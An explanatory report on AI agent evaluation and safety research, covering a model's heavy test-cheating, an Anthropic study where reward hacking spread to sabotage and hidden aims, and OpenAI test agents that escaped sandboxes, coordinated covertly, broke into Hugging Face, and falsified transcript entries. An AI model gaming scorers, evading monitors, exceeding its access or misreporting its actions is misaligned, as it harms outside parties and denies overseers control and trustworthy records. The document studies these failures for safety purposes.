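Cheating of this kind can make an agent's ability very hard to measure. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

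In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's measured result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

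| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. It is extrapolated far beyond the longest task in the test, so it does not show that the model can do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. The lowest may be too low, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

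A developer who scores training tasks faces the same choice as METR, at a much larger scale. METR can mark an attempt as a failure only if it detects the cheating, and in training, undetected cheating earns the same reward as honest work.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that tested whether a model that cheats on programming tests still behaves well everywhere else. The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it further on made-up documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with the signal for success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these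 cheats worked.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave more on every test of other misconduct, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims by appearing to behave well. They also asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, as part of a project like their own. In 12 per cent of attempts it tried to sabotage the work, and its tools were on average only 65 per cent as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat.

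Ordinary safety training, which rewards the model for good answers in conversation, hid much of the problem. The model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a tester who only talked to it would have missed the misbehavior.

Three remedies did work: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and adding a sentence to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The researchers call the third inoculation prompting. With it, the model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers think a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that cheats against instructions also starts to misbehave in other ways. They think this doesn't happen when the instructions permit cheating, because the cheating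 no longer counts as bad behaviour.

The experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the cheats and picked tasks that rewarded them. Still, it spread well beyond anything the score rewarded. The researchers based the remedy on a guess about how the model generalises, which they could test without reading its weights. The remedy doesn't stop the cheating itself, which can do a lot of damage on its own.

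### The attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found.

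The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that it intended to keep off the open internet. It also turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

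The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents stuck on these looked for other approaches, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a service they all used to install software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way.

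OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags and got full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag. But some of the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check this. Hundreds of agents then spent days on ways to fool the check they expected.

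The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 11 July, after some agents had found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined them. About 700 took part, including over 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

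Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. On either account the agents were trying to pass, and OpenAI concludes that their efforts brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

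Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. A scan of all the agents' transcripts found that between three and six considered alerting a human, and none tried.

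### What people noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. The table combines the dates in its two reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left the first notes for one another and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | An alert led staff to the test and the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop |
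| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board |
| 7 and 8 July | Started a new board after the tests resumed | No alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out, and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it made the connection with Hugging Face |

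The managers who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board, although colleagues had already come across it twice, so they fixed the security flaws they could see and restarted the tests. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and could tell that a system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered it.

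### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the internal model and paused some of its reinforcement learning. It is now isolating its sandboxes with several independent barriers instead of one. OpenAI already used another AI model elsewhere to read an agent's reasoning and raise an alarm if something looked wrong. It has extended this monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alarms, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

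OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were very open about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

The company is also changing what it rewards. More of its scorers now assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the cause more directly than a better sandbox does. But agents will also be trained to raise this new score, and one might learn, for example, to report difficult tasks as broken.

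### Selection for a score, or poor containment

Some evidence suggests that the attack is what we should expect from selecting agents for a score. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded it. Selection may also explain the message board. In rare cases during training, agents with no official way to communicate improvised one, and the more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply over the run. People had specified the tasks, the scorer and the limits on method, but the search produced agents that would break those limits to get a task marked as passed.

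It is less clear what the agents had learned to pursue. Christiano expects training to produce models that seek high scores, and the agents' days of reasoning about a scorer fit that well. Their mistake fits too, because an agent seeking a high score can act only on what it expects the scorer to do. But many agents also risked their own tasks to help others. One coordinating agent had recruiters look for agents that were nearly out of time and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results. One agent that agreed wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

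An agent that pursues only its own high score has little reason to help strangers with unrelated tasks, unless it already expects to fail. Such help looks more like what Soares calls a correlate of the training signal. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, where helping others raises the score, and it thinks the improvised communication began as an extension of that training. The outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose, so OpenAI's explanation is still a hypothesis.

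Good evidence also supports a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI contained its agents badly. It gave thousands of them access to the same service, left its monitors off during the test, and restarted work without finding out what had gone wrong. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the test set-up. This preliminary result suggests that the same training can lead to very different behaviour in different surroundings.

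Both explanations can be true, since training explains what the agents tried to do and poor containment explains how far they got. Stricter containment would probably have prevented this attack, and a company could have used it without understanding anything about the agents' weights. But OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. As agents get better at finding such flaws, one model's failure to escape a sandbox becomes weaker evidence that the next model can't escape it.

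The attack doesn't settle whether testing can replace understanding for the strongest systems, because people got a second try after Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI switched them off. One of the outside investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one.

### What readable reasoning is worth

Wijk and colleagues found out what the agents were trying to do without mechanistic interpretability, by reading the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. This counts against the claim that people can't understand an agent's aims without understanding its network.

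The investigation was still hard work. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They found that the model often sided with the agent it was reading about, and once described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

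The investigators also found that agents had inserted false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that no attempt at tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts.

The agents made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. The investigators don't know why. One possibility is that OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing a model for what its reasoning says, so hiding it had never benefited the agents. A model's account of itself can be wrong, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, particularly when its next actions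 follow the plan. But to establish that a stated reason caused an action, the investigators would have had to change the reason and run the agent again. They could not do this with the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

In a post on GPT-5.6 Sol published on 26 June, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. METR argued that if OpenAI could detect and report such cheating, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. That same day, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. The agents had not hidden their reasoning, but OpenAI's monitors were not reading it.

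METR also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't tell whether a model has fewer faults or is hiding them by running an ordinary test before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. The agents in July were already learning to falsify the record of their actions, and investigators will have to work from that kind of record if they can no longer rely on an agent's reasoning.

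## AI agents that search for safety methods

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had spent days searching for a way to get full marks. Some researchers want to direct that kind of effort at AI safety. They accept Sutton's claim that scaled-up search beats human insight and conclude that safety, too, should come from methods that improve with more computation.

### A safety version of the lesson

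*The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay from 2025, presents this view as a corollary of Sutton's. One of its examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Suppose someone asks whether a 200-page contract contains a trap. One system points to clause 14, the other replies that clause 30 cancels it, and the judge only has to read those two clauses. If the method works, a longer and deeper debate gives people more reason to trust the winner.

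Another example is deliberative alignment, in which developers train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A model asked how to open a lock could use extra reasoning time to consider whether the rules allow an answer and what to leave out. More computation would then make its answers safer, without anyone having to understand the weights.

Either method could go wrong as it scales. A dishonest debater might hide a false step in an argument so long that its opponent can't find it, and a model might learn superficial habits that look like following the rules. The essay therefore proposes that theorists work out what each method would lead to with unlimited computation, and that experimenters check whether real systems meet the theorists' assumptions. A commenter suggests training on human feedback as another method that improves with more computation, though the improvement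 depends on how the computation is used. When developers train a model against a learned reward for long enough, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall. The two diverge less if the reward model is larger.

Others draw a bleaker conclusion from Sutton. They regard clever safety techniques as the kind of human insight that Sutton predicts will lose. They think only a general principle can shape the aims of AI systems in the long run, and the one candidate they see is natural selection. In a world full of autonomous agents, those best at getting themselves copied would become the most common, whatever their makers wanted.

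Sutton's examples were contests with a clear score, in which a program with more computation could overtake a more cleverly designed one. A safety method doesn't lose such a contest just because a person invented it, since people invented gradient descent too. The bitter lesson is a stronger objection to methods that need skilled people at every step, and one answer is to automate their work.

### Ten failures and how to score them

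*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the wider task of finding ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models.

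The researchers defined each failure as a specific behaviour. Deception meant making a statement under pressure that contradicts the model's internal knowledge. Prompt injection meant obeying an instruction hidden in a document the model was processing. The other eight were sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, they chose a model with 2 to 7 billion weights that showed the behaviour and had plenty of room to improve.

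They then picked three to five public tests of the failure and calculated, for each test,

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which means multiplying them together and taking the root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, while a method that closes 30 per cent on all three scores 30 per cent. This pushes agents towards methods that work on every test.

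Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a literature survey that other agents had written, shared their results on a forum, and saw a leaderboard. Each submission was a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Agents could use almost any training method and any data that was public or that they made themselves, but they could not use test questions, write the model's answers for it, or copy behaviour from a stronger model. Another copy of Claude read the code before each run to enforce these rules.

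The agents knew which tests they were trying to pass, but never saw the questions. The researchers also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. For all ten failures, the winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

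### Results on unseen cases

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. That alone would prove little, since the agents had searched for methods that raised this score. The researchers therefore held back a second test of each failure that used different material. For power seeking, the agents trained models for one set of text adventures, and the researchers tested the models on another. In all ten held-back tests, the top method on the leaderboard did better than no training.

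They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). The chosen methods improved this rating in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged the behaviour, so the test could have missed faults that Claude models tend to overlook.

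For two failures, Chen and colleagues compared Petri ratings for methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Method | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The second half of the rise in test scores barely reduced either failure. Optimizing for these tests may have stopped helping, or small models may not be able to improve much further in half an hour of training. Eight methods are too few to tell. *The Sweet Lesson* calls for theorists to study this kind of limit, because an agent with unlimited computation would eventually produce a model with perfect scores on the chosen tests, and nobody has shown that such a model would be safe.

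The results were much worse when the agents had only one test to pass. A team working on prompt injection closed 71 per cent of the gap on its one test. On two other tests of the same failure, its winning method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12 per cent on the other. The same thing happened with three larger teams working on jailbreaks. The researchers say it would have been hard to predict which test would lead to the more general method.

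Refusing to help is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-weight model. People expected the agents to exploit refusals, so they had added a check in advance for whether the model refused more harmless requests than the original did. The best submission that passed this check scored 21.6. Every submission that scored higher failed it, including the top one, which scored 48.

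The researchers also tried using a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. In 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri rating, so the rating is no longer an independent test. The released model's training also had to cover far more than ten failures.

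### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to describe a training method. The team implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead.

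The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw any results and could not revise their ideas. The scoring made this a severe handicap, since a recipe that helped on two tests but slightly hurt on a third got zero. An agent would have seen the problem and adjusted the recipe. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

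The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points (one standard deviation), the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was.

Anthropic makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it was. In its announcement, it compares the agents, which closed 85 per cent of the deception gap, with six researchers, who closed 20 per cent on average. But it also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best person closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent without running any experiments.

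Another result fits the bitter lesson better. The team started 30 new searches from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the agents could still draw on human insight, because they read the same human research. In a small trial on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29 per cent of the gap when they had the literature survey and 21 per cent when they did not. The team ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence.

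### What people could explain about the winning methods

Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method and explaining why it should work. Another monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. People can therefore read what each of the 1,601 methods did, which they could not do with DiscoRL's learning rule.

Most of the methods were also familiar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. For deception, the best agent and the best human had the same basic idea, which was to ask the model a question plainly and then train it to give the same answer when someone pressed it to lie.

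A model trained this way may learn to contradict whatever the user says, so the agent also wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the user's statement was true. The model had to build on the true statement and correct the false one. The agent expected this to teach the model to respond to the truth of the statement.

This explains the recipe well, but it is only a hypothesis about the trained model. The agents wrote their reasons before they had any results, and a better score doesn't prove those reasons right. For example, a model might have learned to recognise wrong capital cities without learning anything general about falsehood.

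Chen and colleagues found which ingredients mattered for reducing sycophancy. Agents that could use only ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6 per cent of the gap, however freely they chose the data. When agents could also train the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 19 per cent. With no restrictions, they closed 26 per cent, mainly by changing the copy's internal activity so that it gave the model less sycophantic answers to learn from. These comparisons show roughly what each ingredient contributed, at least for one failure in one model, but they don't show what changed in the weights.

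### More computation without a change of plan

Safety can scale with computation only if agents can turn more computation into better ideas. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to improve small models at tasks such as mathematics and programming in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They distinguished strategy, such as the type of training and the source of the data, from details such as the step size. Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1 per cent). Their choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task.

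Lim and colleagues then gave an agent a journal, a library of training advice, and a second agent to review its work. The first agent did much better. It adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of the 21 suggestions to change strategy.

Extra computation had little effect after a while. On school mathematics, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's budget. On a harder set of competition problems, roughly 14 million more tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been luck. Simply asking the agent to reconsider changed nothing, but when a person told it halfway through to switch to a particular strategy, it scored as much as 17 points higher than it did on its own.

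These experiments used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to train one small model. People also chose when to switch strategies and which one to switch to, so the results show only that a better strategy existed. Chen's agents were a little more flexible. On two of the ten failures, they switched to a different type of training about halfway through the search, once that type had begun to score better. They could see what other agents had tried, which may have helped.

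Lim's and Chen's agents had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data has changed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

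The two agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own. But they tested these on small or artificial data sets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented the failures as findings. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, and they responded by adding caveats. One human reviewer said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none exist.

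Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own answers to compare it with. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. So far, the evidence suggests that agents can use computation to make progress when someone gives them a good metric, but use it poorly when they must also decide what counts as progress.

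### Whether capability benefits first

Soares expects research that advances alignment to advance capability sooner. Agents that can find a training recipe for honesty can also look for one for mathematics, and any company can use the same software for either goal. In Lim's experiments, an agent working alone raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 11 to 65 per cent.

Chen and colleagues share some of this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More serious failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see a single failure. Chen and colleagues therefore fear that safety will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

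The methods the agents found did not themselves make models more capable, and they usually made models slightly worse at following instructions. A company that will automate its capability research anyway would also be safer if it assigned some of its agents to safety research. Neither point refutes Soares's argument, because his claim is about which gains come first, and these studies give no reason to expect safety gains first.

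### Telling a real solution from a fake one

Soares also argues that without a theory of how AI minds work, nobody can tell a real solution to alignment from a fake one. The ten failures are a partial counterexample. The prompt injection method closed 71 per cent of the gap on one test, but the researchers showed that it was a fake solution by running two more tests, which required no theory of the network.

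But they did need to know what to test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", but fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks. The later version drops that wording and removes "reliably" from the title. It also acknowledges that new or rare failures may have no test, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's agents learned to break limits for a reward at that stage of training.

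Monitors detected agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Even honest agents could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets aside sabotage and plain failure, and argues that automated research could still produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Much alignment research has no clear right answer, so its errors are hard to catch, and a company might release a dangerous system in the false belief that it is safe. Kirgis's agents wrote papers bad enough for experts to reject with confidence, but agents that wrote better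 and had equally poor judgement would be more dangerous.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using agents for the experimental work that is easier to check, and having them test and improve the methods for judging everything else. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study would be a good place to start. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they judged only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a good one. Researchers could find out by giving the AI reviewers good and bad unpublished papers. Researchers have no comparable way to test a judge of plans for controlling an AI system stronger than any that exists, because no such plan is known to work yet.
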